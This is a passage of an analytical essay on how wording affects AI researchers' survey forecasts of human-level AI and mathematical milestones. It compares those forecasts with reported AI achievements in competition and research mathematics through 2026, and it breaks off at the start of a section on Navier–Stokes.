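In 2023, respondents to one version of the HLMI question gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 17 years. Respondents to another version gave it an even chance within 34 years, although both versions defined HLMI identically. AI Impacts had assigned the versions at random, so differences between the two groups are very unlikely to explain the gap. The surveys contain several such comparisons, some planned and some accidental, which give a rough idea of how much a date such as 2045 depends on how the question is asked.

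### Naming the years or naming the probabilities

Someone who thinks there is an even chance of HLMI within 20 years should answer 50% when a fixed-years question names 20 years, and 20 years when a fixed-probabilities question names 50%. Grace and colleagues call the two forms logically equivalent in their paper on the 2016 survey, but they found that the form affected the answers to every prediction question in that survey, as it had in the pilot studies.

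Each respondent to the 2023 survey saw the same form of question throughout, either fixed-years or fixed-probabilities. The HLMI question received 837 usable answers in the first form and 875 in the second. Grace and colleagues pooled all of these to get the published forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, which falls between the two forms' separate dates of 2040 and 2057.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect in a 2019 survey from outside the AI Impacts series. The respondents were authors at NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences that AI Impacts had used in 2016.

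| Survey | How much sooner HLMI arrives in fixed-probabilities answers | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 29% | Individual respondents' 50% years, adjusted for region, seniority and other traits |
| 2019 | 57% | Individual respondents' 50% years, adjusted for similar traits |
| 2023 | 50% | The 50% years of two pooled forecasts |

The 2016 figure is weak evidence on its own because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 49%. Based on all three surveys, respondents probably predict a wait for HLMI about half as long when the question gives them probabilities and asks for years.

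Nobody knows which form gives the more accurate date, as Grace and colleagues say in the preprint of the 2023 survey, so they give the two equal weight. The choice of form matters when comparing surveys. Other surveys of HLMI dates in the years before 2016 used the fixed-probabilities form, so their respondents would look more optimistic than those of AI Impacts even if both groups held the same opinions.

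### Why the two forms might differ

One possible cause is anchoring, the tendency of people who are unsure of a number to stay close to one they have just seen. A question that names 10, 20 and 40 years suggests that HLMI is likely to arrive within that range. A respondent who expected it in six years might take this as a hint that hers is a fringe view, and lower her probability for year ten. The fixed-probabilities form names no years, so she can write 3, 6 and 15. However, the same anchors would pull someone who expected HLMI in 200 years towards an earlier date, so the net effect depends on how many respondents expect it before the named years and how many expect it after.

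The fixed-probabilities form asks for the year in which the chance of HLMI reaches 90%, which implies that such a year exists. Respondents who doubt that HLMI will ever arrive can write "never", but some probably accept the premise and enter a large number instead.

People may also avoid extreme probabilities such as 1% or 99%. This would explain the later dates in the fixed-years form only if they avoided high probabilities more than low ones. Suppose every respondent moves every probability halfway towards 50%, so that 10% becomes 30% and 90% becomes 70%. The average also moves halfway towards 50%, so in a year where it was already 50% it does not change. The pooled forecast becomes flatter, but its 50% year stays the same, at least before any curve is fitted. Stronger avoidance of high probabilities is plausible, since an 80% chance of machines outdoing people at everything within 20 years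 is a bolder forecast than a 20% chance.

The AI surveys have not tested any of these explanations separately. Random assignment shows that the form changes the answer, but not why. To test anchoring, a survey could keep the fixed-years form and vary the years at random, asking some respondents about 5, 10 and 20 years and others about 20, 50 and 100. To find out which form is more accurate, analysts could score the two groups separately on the survey tasks that AI has since performed and on those whose predicted dates have passed without AI performing them.

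The last date in the fixed-years questions was 50 years away, except in the HLMI question, where it was 40. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Grace and colleagues explain that this was an error in the earlier surveys, which they repeated to keep the rounds comparable. (The 2016 paper confusingly gives the years as 10, 25 and 50.) The difference is close to the anchoring test, but no random group saw the HLMI question with 50 years, so nobody can measure the error's effect. For a rough estimate, suppose a respondent would give 80% to the last year offered, whether it was 40 or 50. An exponential curve through that point has a median of 17 years if the last year is 40, and 22 if it is 50. The error might therefore have made the fixed-years dates for HLMI a few years too early. It had no effect on the half of the sample that didn't get fixed-years questions.

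### Whether the effect reaches the mathematical tasks

The survey papers do not split the forecasts for the mathematical tasks by question form. The 2016 paper reports that question form affected the answers to all its prediction questions, and the 2023 paper describes the dates from fixed-years questions as systematically later. The 22-year forecast for publishable theorems is therefore probably an average of an earlier date and a later one. Anyone could calculate the size of the difference for mathematics from the anonymized 2023 responses, which AI Impacts has put online.

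If wording affected answers about the theorem task as much as it affected answers about HLMI, the fixed-probabilities form would give about 16 years (2039) and the fixed-years form about 31 (2054). The effect may be smaller, because respondents may have firmer opinions about a specific achievement than about HLMI, and firm opinions are harder to sway through wording.

With about 125 respondents per form, the two pooled probabilities could differ by up to about 12 percentage points by chance. An effect as large as the one for HLMI would separate them by around 24 points near the middle of the curve, so it should be visible in the 2023 data, but an effect half that size could easily go unnoticed. In 2016, only 31 people answered the theorem question and 45 the Putnam question, so the two forms could differ by around 30 points by chance. The 2016 data, and the 2016 paper's statement about all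 its questions, are therefore weak evidence about any single task.

### Every task or every occupation

The largest wording effect in the series is the gap between the dates forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and for full automation of labor (FAOL). AI Impacts put the two questions to different random subsets of respondents, and in every round those asked about occupations (FAOL) gave a far later date than those asked about tasks (HLMI). The 2024 dates come from press reports.

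| Survey | 50% year for HLMI (every task) | 50% year for FAOL (every occupation) | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap in years is smaller at the early end of the forecasts. In 2023 the pooled forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037. Counting from 2023, though, FAOL was forecast to take between three and a half and four times as long as HLMI at both the 10% and 50% points.

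The two sets of dates are hard to reconcile. A surgeon's work consists of tasks such as reading scans, planning operations, cutting and talking to patients. Once machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, they do all of these better too, as well as the tasks in every other occupation. If anything, the definitions suggest that FAOL should come first, because it requires only that someone could build the machines and it leaves out tasks that are not part of any job.

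The inconsistency appears even when the question is about a single occupation. In 2016, respondents who had studied in North America gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 74 years, but put the automation of AI researchers 124 years away. For those who had studied in Asia, the figures were 30 and 109 years. The Asian group also put FAOL 104 years away, slightly before the automation of AI researchers, although FAOL includes that occupation and so cannot come first. These groups were small, as only 97 people answered the FAOL question that year. But in the much larger 2023 survey, the pooled forecasts also put the automation of surgeons and AI researchers later than HLMI.

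Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they list several possibilities. One is that only the preamble to the HLMI question ruled out major disruption to science, so people answering about FAOL could consider a war or a collapse in research. This could explain part of the gap, but respondents would have to be extraordinarily pessimistic for it to explain all of it. Adamczewski's recalculation of the 2023 data gives FAOL only a 20% chance by 2051, compared with more than 50% for HLMI. For disruption to explain that whole difference, respondents would have to think it would prevent FAOL in at least 60% of the cases where AI would otherwise have achieved it by then.

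Another possibility is that respondents included physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. The forecasts for individual milestones don't support this well. AI researchers do little physical work, but respondents still expected their occupation to be automated after HLMI. Respondents also expected a machine to be able to wire a house within 17 years, seven years before HLMI.

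Some respondents may have confused feasibility with adoption, despite the instructions. The word "occupation" brings to mind employers, licences and trade unions, so a person asked when a machine could replace surgeons can easily start estimating when hospitals would allow it. This explanation is more convincing for surgeons than for AI researchers, whose employers would presumably be among the first to use a machine that did the job better and more cheaply.

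The order of the questions is the most promising explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when each of the survey's four named occupations would be automated, then did the same for an occupation they thought would be among the last. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they reached "all occupations", and could not consistently give FAOL an earlier date than that case. The HLMI question had no such exercise, so respondents could answer it by picturing a typical task, even though the definition says "every task".

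The changes between 2022 and 2023 fit this account. Among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities form, the average 50% date moved 38 years earlier for FAOL and 32 years earlier for the occupation they had named as one of the last to be automated, but only 12 years earlier for HLMI. (These averages leave out the most extreme answers.) The FAOL answers seem to move closely with those for the last occupations, although the margins of error are wide. A survey could test the idea by asking half its respondents to name the hardest task they can think of before they answer about HLMI. If their dates moved towards those for FAOL, that would suggest people give earlier dates for HLMI because they haven't considered the hard cases.

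A different kind of question gives some support to the HLMI dates. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it, and the analysts projected that rate forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for FAOL. Grace and colleagues warn that this is a very rough estimate. Areas of AI don't correspond to tasks, and if HLMI depends on the hardest areas, the median projection will be too early.

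All three mathematical questions were about tasks. If AI Impacts had asked when machines could replace research mathematicians, the date might well have been decades after 2045. The nearest comparison is in machine learning, where respondents thought AI was 19 years from being able to research and write a paper fit for a leading conference, but more than 24 years from automating AI researchers, which they placed after HLMI. Some of that difference is reasonable, because a researcher's job includes much more than writing one paper.

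The forecast for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics also fits poorly with the HLMI forecast. Its 50% year was 27 years away, three years after machines were supposed to do every task better than people. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, because a machine could be better than every human mathematician and still fail to solve problems that none of them have solved. Three years is also within the margin of error. But it would be unwise to read the HLMI date as a considered forecast about research mathematics.

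### Examples and added detail

The largest wording effect Grace and colleagues discuss comes from a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues on forecasting existential risks. In one part of the study, college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. Those who saw examples of low-probability events with their odds gave estimates almost a million times lower than those who answered in a different format. That is roughly the difference between 5% and one in 20 million.

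A likely reason is that people have little feeling for small probabilities. Someone who thinks an event is very unlikely may write 1% or 5% because those are the smallest numbers they normally use. A list of rare events with their odds shows them that "very unlikely" can mean one in a million.

Grace and colleagues think their respondents' technical training may make them less susceptible to wording effects. They add that respondents who had thought more about the social impacts of very advanced AI gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, though one might have expected experience with small probabilities to lower those estimates. I would not put much weight on that comparison since, as they acknowledge, people may think a lot about a danger because they already consider it likely.

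Wording could not shift the 50% year for a mathematical task by six orders of magnitude, because the pooled probability is an average. Replacing one person's 1% with one in a million lowers that person's contribution by only one percentage point. Wording matters more for the chance of success within the first two or three years. The survey never asked for a small chance over a short period or helped respondents express one. The shortest period in the fixed-years form was ten years, and the lowest probability in the fixed-probabilities form was 10%.

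Adding detail to a question can also raise people's estimates, even when the detail makes the outcome less likely. In 2023, 1,321 respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16%. Another 661 estimated the probability that this would happen because people were unable to control advanced AI. This is only one way it could happen, so it can't be more likely, but the median was 10% and the mean 19%. The same questions also produced medians of 5% and 10% in 2022. A specific story probably makes an outcome easier to imagine. With FAOL, by contrast, thinking about specific occupations seems to have made success look harder, so more detail may not always push estimates in the same direction.

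Some wording changes have no visible effect. For half the respondents, a 2023 question about how much society should prioritize AI safety research included an extra example of such research, measuring and reducing bias in AI models. Their answers were practically the same as those of the other half.

### When the definition itself changes

The AI Impacts surveys kept the same definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from 2016 onwards. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues gave most of their respondents a new definition, under which machines reach human level when they collectively outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of the tasks that matter to the economy.

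This definition sets a much lower bar. Machines can fail at up to a tenth of economically relevant tasks, they are compared with the median worker, and they do not have to be cheaper. A machine could meet the definition without being able to do any research mathematics, because mathematicians' work is a tiny part of the economy and would fit easily within the tenth of tasks that machines can fail.

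The 289 respondents who answered the new question in 2019 gave a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by 2060. When Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 data with the same method, they got 2058 for the older definition, even though it was harder to meet. Researchers may have become more cautious between 2016 and 2019, by about enough to offset the easier definition. Or they may have paid little attention to the definition and given a date for their own idea of human-level AI both times.

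In the same study, Zhang and colleagues also asked the 2016 respondents about HLMI again, using the original wording. For the 49 people whose answers they could match, the 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076. This fits with opinion becoming more cautious, but the group was so small that the change was not statistically significant.

The study would have been more informative if it had randomly assigned one of the two definitions to each new respondent. Only returning respondents saw the old definition, so a comparison between the two groups mixes the effect of the wording with differences between the people. The last date in the fixed-years questions also differed, at 50 years for new respondents and 40 for returning ones. The 2060 date therefore does not belong in a series with the AI Impacts dates, even though it came from many of the same kinds of researchers.

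### Whether the answers still carry information

Researchers give 17 years or 34 depending on the form of the question, and 2047 or 2116 depending on whether it mentions tasks or jobs. A skeptic could conclude that the surveys measure nothing, perhaps because researchers have no real opinion and make up a number on the spot. Grace and colleagues partly agree, writing that large effects from seemingly unimportant changes suggest that even the pooled answer to a particular question is not an accurate guide.

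The effect of wording is a good reason to distrust any single date. The change between two surveys can still be informative, even when both dates are wrong, if the question is worded the same way each time and the wording distorts the answers by about the same amount. Similarly, a bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high will still show whether someone has gained weight.

Forecasts for human-level AI moved earlier under both wordings of the question, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), in each survey after 2022. The date moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL between 2022 and 2023, then 5 and 18 years earlier between 2023 and 2024. Between 2016 and 2022, however, HLMI moved one year earlier while FAOL moved 26 years later. The earlier FAOL figures came from only 97 and 202 people, so the 26-year shift may be mostly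 noise, but small trends still call for caution.

The 2023 shift toward earlier HLMI forecasts also appears when the form of the question stays fixed. Among respondents who answered with a number of years, the average moved about 12 years earlier (95% confidence interval roughly 8 to 17). The fixed-years question produced the later of the two 2023 forecasts, at 34 years, but this was still earlier than the previous year's combined forecast of 37 years.

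Differences between groups of respondents can also persist when the wording changes. In 2016, people who had studied in Asia expected both HLMI and FAOL decades earlier than people who had studied in North America. After adjusting for other traits, the North American group's individual dates for HLMI were almost three times as far away, a larger difference than the form of the question made in that survey. This suggests that respondents were not simply reacting to the numbers in front of them. The evidence from 2019 is less clear. Region made a large difference when Zhang and colleagues considered only personal characteristics, but once they added features of the survey, the form of the question was the only significant predictor.

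For the mathematical tasks, the most useful comparisons are therefore between rounds that used the same wording, and changes are safer to express as proportions than as years. If the fixed-years form doubles every answer, a fall from 20 years to 10 will appear as a fall from 40 to 20, which is twice as many years but still a halving.

Even if the wording stays the same, the distortion may change as the expected dates get closer. A fixed-years question whose first date is ten years away works fairly well for people who expect to wait 20 or 30 years. But suppose opinion moved from an even chance within three years to an even chance within one. On an exponential curve, the right answer for year ten would be 90% in the first case and 99.9% in the second, but a respondent who avoids extreme probabilities might write 90% both times.

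## What AI researchers have forecast for mathematics

In 2016, respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave AI a 50% chance of routinely proving publishable theorems within about 43 years. By 2023, that forecast had fallen to 22 years. The forecast for matching the best Putnam entrants fell further, from 34 years to less than ten. The surveys used the same wording for both tasks throughout, but each 2016 figure came from only a few dozen people.

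### The dates in each survey

| Task | Survey | Years to a 50% chance | Calendar year | 25–75% range | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2016 | 33.8 | About 2050 | Chart only | 45 |
| | 2022 | Chart only | Chart only | Chart only | Roughly 100 |
| | 2023 | Less than 10 | 2033 or earlier | Chart only | About 250 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2016 | 43.4 | About 2059 | Chart only | 31 |
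| | 2022 | Chart only | Chart only | Chart only | Roughly 100 |
| | 2023 | 22 | About 2045 | Chart only | About 250 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem | 2016, 2022 | Not asked | | | |
| | 2023 | 27 | About 2050 | Chart only | About 250 |
| All three tasks | 2024 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

"Chart only" means the analysts plotted a value without printing the number. They did this for all the middle ranges, which run from the year the pooled forecast reaches 25% to the year it reaches 75%. If the forecast for publishable theorems followed an exponential curve that reaches 50% after 22 years, its middle range would run from about 2032 (after nine years) to about 2067 (after 44 years). The real range is probably wider, because disagreement between respondents flattens a pooled forecast.

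Grace and colleagues list every task with a 50% date more than ten years away, and the limit for the Putnam in 2023 comes from its absence from that list. The 2022 respondent numbers are estimated from that year's 5,218 sets of answers about milestones of all kinds.

The available press coverage of the 2024 survey gives new dates for HLMI and FAOL but not for mathematics. The HLMI date moved earlier by five years. It would be risky to assume that the mathematical dates moved with it, because the theorem forecast does not seem to have done so the last time the HLMI date changed.

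### How the dates have moved since 2016

The fall in the Putnam forecast is too large to be explained by the small sample alone. With 45 respondents, chance could shift the pooled probability by up to about 15 percentage points. On an exponential curve, a shift that large could reduce the estimated wait from a true value of 34 years to 21, which is still more than twice the 2023 figure.

The theorem forecast is less reliable. Only 31 people answered in 2016, so random variation could have shifted the pooled probability by up to about 18 percentage points, and the forecast for reaching 50% probability could have been anywhere from 24 to 71 years. The low end is close to the 2023 forecast of 22 years, so researchers' opinions may have changed only a little, although the wait appears to have halved.

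Forecasts for both tasks moved earlier, which was unusual. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Grace and colleagues compare the newer forecasts for 18 of the 2016 tasks with the original ones, and find that 15 moved later and only three earlier. They do not name the three, but the printed figures suggest that these were the Putnam, publishable theorems and writing a *New York Times* bestseller, the only tasks that the 2016 respondents had put more than 30 years away. Forecasts for nearer tasks moved later. For example, respondents in 2016 expected a machine to fold laundry as well as a shop employee by about 2022, but this had still not happened in 2023.

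Small samples may explain some of this pattern. When a few dozen people answer each question, the most extreme results are usually extreme partly by chance, and they tend to move closer to the rest when the question is asked again. The latest dates forecast in 2016 were therefore the most likely to move earlier, whatever happened in AI.

Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% dates for the 32 repeated tasks moved 1.0 year earlier on average, while the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. The dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. Counting in years exaggerates the contrast with HLMI, because a task that is eight years away cannot move 13 years closer. If respondents expected a task in 2032 when surveyed in 2022, and in 2031 when surveyed in 2023, the wait would have fallen from ten years to eight, or by a fifth. The wait for HLMI fell by about a third.

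Publishable theorems had plenty of room to move and apparently did not. Among people who answered fixed-probabilities questions, the average wait for theorems stayed the same while the wait for HLMI fell by about 12 years, a difference too large to be likely by chance. (Since the answers were numbers of years, an unchanged answer puts the date itself about a year later.)

The same group's average forecast wait for the Putnam task fell by about three years, the fourth-largest fall among the 32 tasks, but the confidence interval runs from a rise of five years to a fall of eleven. Seven tasks showed a statistically significant change, all towards earlier dates, but neither mathematical task was among them.

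If the pooled theorem forecast was as steady as these answers, it changed before the 2022 survey, whereas the HLMI forecast changed almost entirely afterward. From 2016 to 2023, the theorem date moved from 2059 to 2045 and the HLMI date from 2061 to 2047. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes that round as a rerun of the 2016 survey with almost identical questions, so different wording is unlikely to explain the earlier change in the theorem forecast.

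OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected machines to outperform people at everything much sooner than they had in 2022, but they did not expect machines to prove theorems noticeably sooner.

### Where mathematics ranked among the tasks

In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers forecast later dates for proving publishable theorems and for the Putnam mathematics competition than for any of the other 30 tasks. In 2023, the two tasks with the latest dates, out of 39, were proving publishable theorems and solving an open mathematical problem, a task new to the survey.

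In 2023, only six tasks had a 50% date more than ten years away. The other four were working out the physical laws of a virtual world (12 years), replicating a machine-learning study (12), wiring a house (17) and writing a machine-learning paper (19). All but the wiring involve some kind of research.

The exact order within this group is uncertain. On exponential curves, the forecasts for theorems and the open problem differ by about seven percentage points near the middle, but chance alone could produce a difference of about nine. The forecasts for theorems and the machine-learning paper are even closer. The data support the conclusion that respondents expected the open problem later than the machine-learning paper or the wiring. Respondents also clearly expected both mathematical research tasks later than the great majority of the 39 tasks.

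By 2023 the Putnam was no longer in this late group. Nine tasks come after it in the chart of 2023 forecasts, including beating the fastest human runners over five kilometers with a two-legged robot. The gap between the forecasts for competition and research mathematics changed little, from about ten years in 2016 to at least twelve in 2023. But the forecast wait for the Putnam fell from more than three quarters of the wait for publishable theorems to less than half.

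Respondents' answers about which occupations machines would take over last most often fell under "Computer and Mathematical" (91 answers), ahead of "Life, Physical, and Social Science" (77) and healthcare practitioners and technicians (56). At first glance, this seems to be further evidence that researchers consider mathematics hard to automate.

These categories come from O*NET, a database of occupations in the United States, and the first one covers programmers, data scientists, statisticians and actuaries as well as mathematicians. Grace and colleagues do not say how many people wrote "mathematician". There may have been very few, since most respondents know far more about computing jobs. The whole category was the most common choice, but only about 12% of the 774 people who answered the FAOL question chose it.

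### Whether the forecasts contradict each other

AI researchers surveyed in 2023 forecast that AI would solve a famous open problem in 2050, three years after reaching high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). These dates may contradict each other, depending on whether people can already solve such problems.

Publishable theorems provide a stricter test of the forecasts than the open problem does. Mathematicians already prove theorems for top journals, so HLMI, which would do every task better than human workers, would have to be able to prove them too. The chance that AI can prove publishable theorems by a given year therefore cannot be lower than the chance of HLMI by that year. Both surveys with printed figures are consistent with this, with theorems forecast 1.6 years before HLMI in 2016 and two years before it in 2023.

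Taken literally, the narrow gap between the forecasts leaves almost no chance that machines in 2045 will excel at mathematics but be unable to wire a house. If the chance of HLMI follows an exponential curve that reaches 50% at 24 years, it is 47% at 22 years, when the chance for theorems is 50%. HLMI would include the ability to prove theorems, so in 47 of every 50 cases where machines could prove publishable theorems by 2045, they could also do everything else that people do for a living. Few respondents are likely to have meant this, particularly since the theorem task requires no physical work.

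No such rule connects HLMI with the open problem, because human workers have not solved that problem. In the 23 years before the survey, people solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, so machines slightly better than the best mathematicians could easily go several years without solving another. A forecast that puts the solution three years after HLMI is therefore coherent.

It is still a demanding one, but solving any problem on the list would count. Because HLMI is cheaper than human labor, a laboratory could also set a very large number of these machines to work on the whole list at once. Both points suggest that a solution would follow HLMI quickly.

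A specialized system might also solve a famous problem long before HLMI, just as chess programs that could do nothing else beat the world champion. The more likely a respondent thinks this is, the earlier their date for the open problem becomes, without changing their HLMI date. To put the open problem three years after HLMI, a respondent would have to think a specialized success unlikely and also expect machines that surpass every mathematician to need some time to solve the problem.

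There is no evidence that any one respondent held this combination of views. The two dates come from largely different groups, with 1,714 people answering about HLMI and about 250 answering about the open problem. If AI Impacts assigned the questions independently, around 150 people answered both. Their answers would show whether any of them expected the open problem to be solved later than HLMI, but Grace and colleagues do not report this comparison.

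Chance could also explain the order. With about 250 respondents, the 50% point for the open problem could reasonably lie from 23 to 32 years away, a range that includes the 24 years for HLMI.

The main explanation is probably that the HLMI forecast is unstable. The 2022 respondents put HLMI at 2060. If AI Impacts had also asked them about the open problem, and they had answered 2050 as the 2023 respondents did, the famous problem would have come ten years before HLMI and the order would not have seemed odd. The order in 2023 may therefore reflect how far the HLMI date had just moved, and be little evidence of how hard researchers think the mathematics is.

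### The missing reasons

None of the papers on the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys reports why respondents forecast late dates for mathematics. Respondents entered only three numbers for each task. They could write an answer to the question about the last occupations to be automated, but they were asked only to name an occupation.

Respondents also received less background information for mathematics than for several other tasks. According to the question about Go, DeepMind's program AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, compared with about 50,000 in the lifetime of the champion Lee Sedol. According to a question about Atari games, an early system had beaten professional game testers at 47% of the games after hundreds of hours of play. The theorem question contained no information about what AI systems could already prove.

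Without the respondents' reasons, it is difficult to tell which later events should have changed their minds. Someone who thought AI could not sustain a long argument should respond differently to a new proof than someone who doubted that AI could choose an interesting question. AI Impacts could easily learn these reasons by asking some of the people who see the theorem question to add a sentence explaining their dates.

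## What AI systems have done in mathematics, set against the survey tasks

By December 2026, AI systems had matched the best Putnam entrants and arguably solved a famous open problem without human help. There was less evidence that they could routinely prove publishable theorems of their own choosing. The 2023 respondents expected the open problem to take five years longer than the theorems, so AI seems to be completing these two tasks in the opposite order.

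### The Putnam competition

The first task requires a system to do as well as the best human entrants. The wording sets no time limit, and the system can write its answers in any form.

The start-up Axiom Math reported that its system, AxiomProver, solved all twelve problems on the December 2025 paper. It solved eight during exam hours and the other four over the following days. AxiomProver wrote its solutions as formal proofs in Lean, so a program checked them instead of a human grader. Axiom published the proofs, so anyone can confirm that they pass the check and that the Lean statements match the questions.

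Eight problems are worth 80 points out of 120. The top human score on the 2024 paper was 90, so AxiomProver arguably fell slightly short if the exam's time limit is applied, although papers vary in difficulty. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 on the 2024 paper. However, that paper had been public for almost a year, and solutions may have been in the model's training data.

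The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, provides better evidence about time limits. In July 2025 a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems within the contestants' time limit, writing in ordinary language. The Olympiad's coordinators gave it 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI reported the same score for one of its models, graded by three former medalists. In 2026 companies claimed perfect scores, which deserve less weight where the organizers did not mark the answers.

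AI has therefore met the conditions of the Putnam task. The time limit affects only whether it did so in December 2025 or some months later.

### Why a benchmark is not research

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematical problems that the research organization Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. Research mathematicians wrote the hardest group, Tier 4. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

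The two scores come from different versions of the test. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a corrected set of 43 problems, down from 50, after a review found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. These errors can't explain the low score in 2025. Even if they had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, a perfect system would still have scored 58%.

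A score of 97.6% shows great technical ability, but FrontierMath differs from research in the same ways a competition does, and it doesn't even require proofs. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a number, that a program can compare with the author's. A system can get full credit by spotting a pattern in small cases and guessing the general rule, which in research would be only a conjecture.

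### Proving theorems that other people chose

The publishable-theorem task requires a system to work autonomously, routinely prove theorems good enough for top journals, and decide what to prove. Most of the evidence concerns questions that people had already chosen.

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own unpublished research in a project called First Proof. They had already proved the answers but kept the proofs encrypted for about a week so that no system could find them online. Google DeepMind reported that most of the experts it consulted judged six answers from its system Aletheia to be correct, although they disagreed about one of the six. OpenAI at first thought six of its answers were probably right, then accepted that one of them was wrong.

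First Proof is closer to research than FrontierMath is, because the systems had to write proofs and experts had to read them. The questions were still modest, each with a proof of about five pages or less, the size of a step within a research paper. The systems also had the information that a mathematician had already found a proof. OpenAI's staff gave its model no mathematical ideas, but for some questions they chose the best of several attempts or asked the model to expand a proof after experts had commented on it.

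The results later in the year were far more important. In May OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. A correct disproof of such a well-known conjecture would easily interest a top journal.

In October OpenAI announced two more results of this kind. According to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката*, OpenAI claimed that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a statement about how waves concentrate that Christopher Sogge formulated in 1991. It also claimed that they had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how quickly any algorithm can solve certain logical problems. Hundreds of papers depend on that hypothesis.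 OpenAI had a Lean version of each proof within a day and published both so that outsiders could check them. Three computer scientists agreed to lead a review of the Exponential Time Hypothesis result.

People had posed all these questions. People also posed the 68 open Erdős problems that Epoch AI collected to test AI systems, so even a perfect score on that set would not show whether AI systems can choose which theorems to prove.

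Somebody may also have already solved an old problem that is listed as open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing the problems, explained that the model had found published solutions he had not known about. A search like this can save mathematicians a lot of time, but a journal would not publish the result as a new theorem.

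### "Routinely", "autonomously" and "generating the theorems"

Whether AI proves theorems routinely depends partly on what "routinely" means. If it means "often", the 722 manuscripts OpenAI published in October 2026 are strong evidence that AI does. They came from an unreleased model, and many include Lean proofs (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). If only one in ten contained a theorem fit for a top journal, the model would have produced about 72 such theorems in a short time, more than most mathematicians publish in a career.

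However, nobody can assume that one in ten is right, since OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Referees would also have to judge whether the theorems are new and interesting, and they can take many months over a single paper. Few or no accepted papers by December 2026 is therefore weak evidence against the model.

"Routinely" could also mean that most attempts succeed. An outsider would need to know about the failures as well as the successes to judge this. In September OpenAI set its agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others, but announced a solution to only one of the prize problems. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) gives the total output as about 300 billion tokens (units of text), of which about 130 billion went to the problem OpenAI says it solved. More than half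 therefore went to other problems, although some of that produced a useful result on a related one. However, a system could constantly fail at Millennium problems and still prove more ordinary theorems easily.

The manuscripts may also be far from publishable. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a Brown University mathematician who uses AI in his own research, told NPR that OpenAI's September paper was "not written for humans" and did not explain which parts were important. A journal could reasonably ask for a complete rewrite. However, the survey task concerns publishable theorems, so an important theorem with an unreadable proof might still count. The standard is higher if the respondents imagined a finished paper.

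The evidence for autonomy is better. Google DeepMind reports that Aletheia answered the First Proof questions without human help, and OpenAI's large runs involved thousands of agents that worked together for days. People still decided which results to announce, as a university does for its mathematicians, but they also chose the problems, which is part of the task.

The best example of an AI system choosing a theorem is an earlier result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of primes. Anthropic says the result was an unintended by-product of a request about the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude could not resolve at the time. Claude offered to write up its findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check them. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the work, and another employee worked with Claude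 on a Lean version.

Claude seems to have recognized that it had found something worth publishing, which is part of what the survey task requires. People had chosen the subject and the work was related to earlier research, so Claude did not start from nothing. Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* also describes the result as progress on an existing open question, and reports that mathematicians were impressed. The result is one good example of what the task requires a system to do repeatedly.

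So nobody has shown that AI can perform the full publishable-theorem task, though it may be feasible in the survey's sense. A lab could have a model propose a few thousand conjectures, prove as many as possible and submit the most interesting. This might already work if the model that produced the 722 manuscripts were also good at choosing interesting theorems. Experts could test this by reading a random sample of the results without knowing whether a person or a machine had chosen each theorem.

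### The Navier–Stokes problem

In the open-problem task, a system receives a list of long-standing unsolved problems and solves one without further human input. The attempt that best fits this description is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions must stay smooth, or whether the equations can break down, with the speed becoming infinite within a finite time. Mathematicians call this a blowup.

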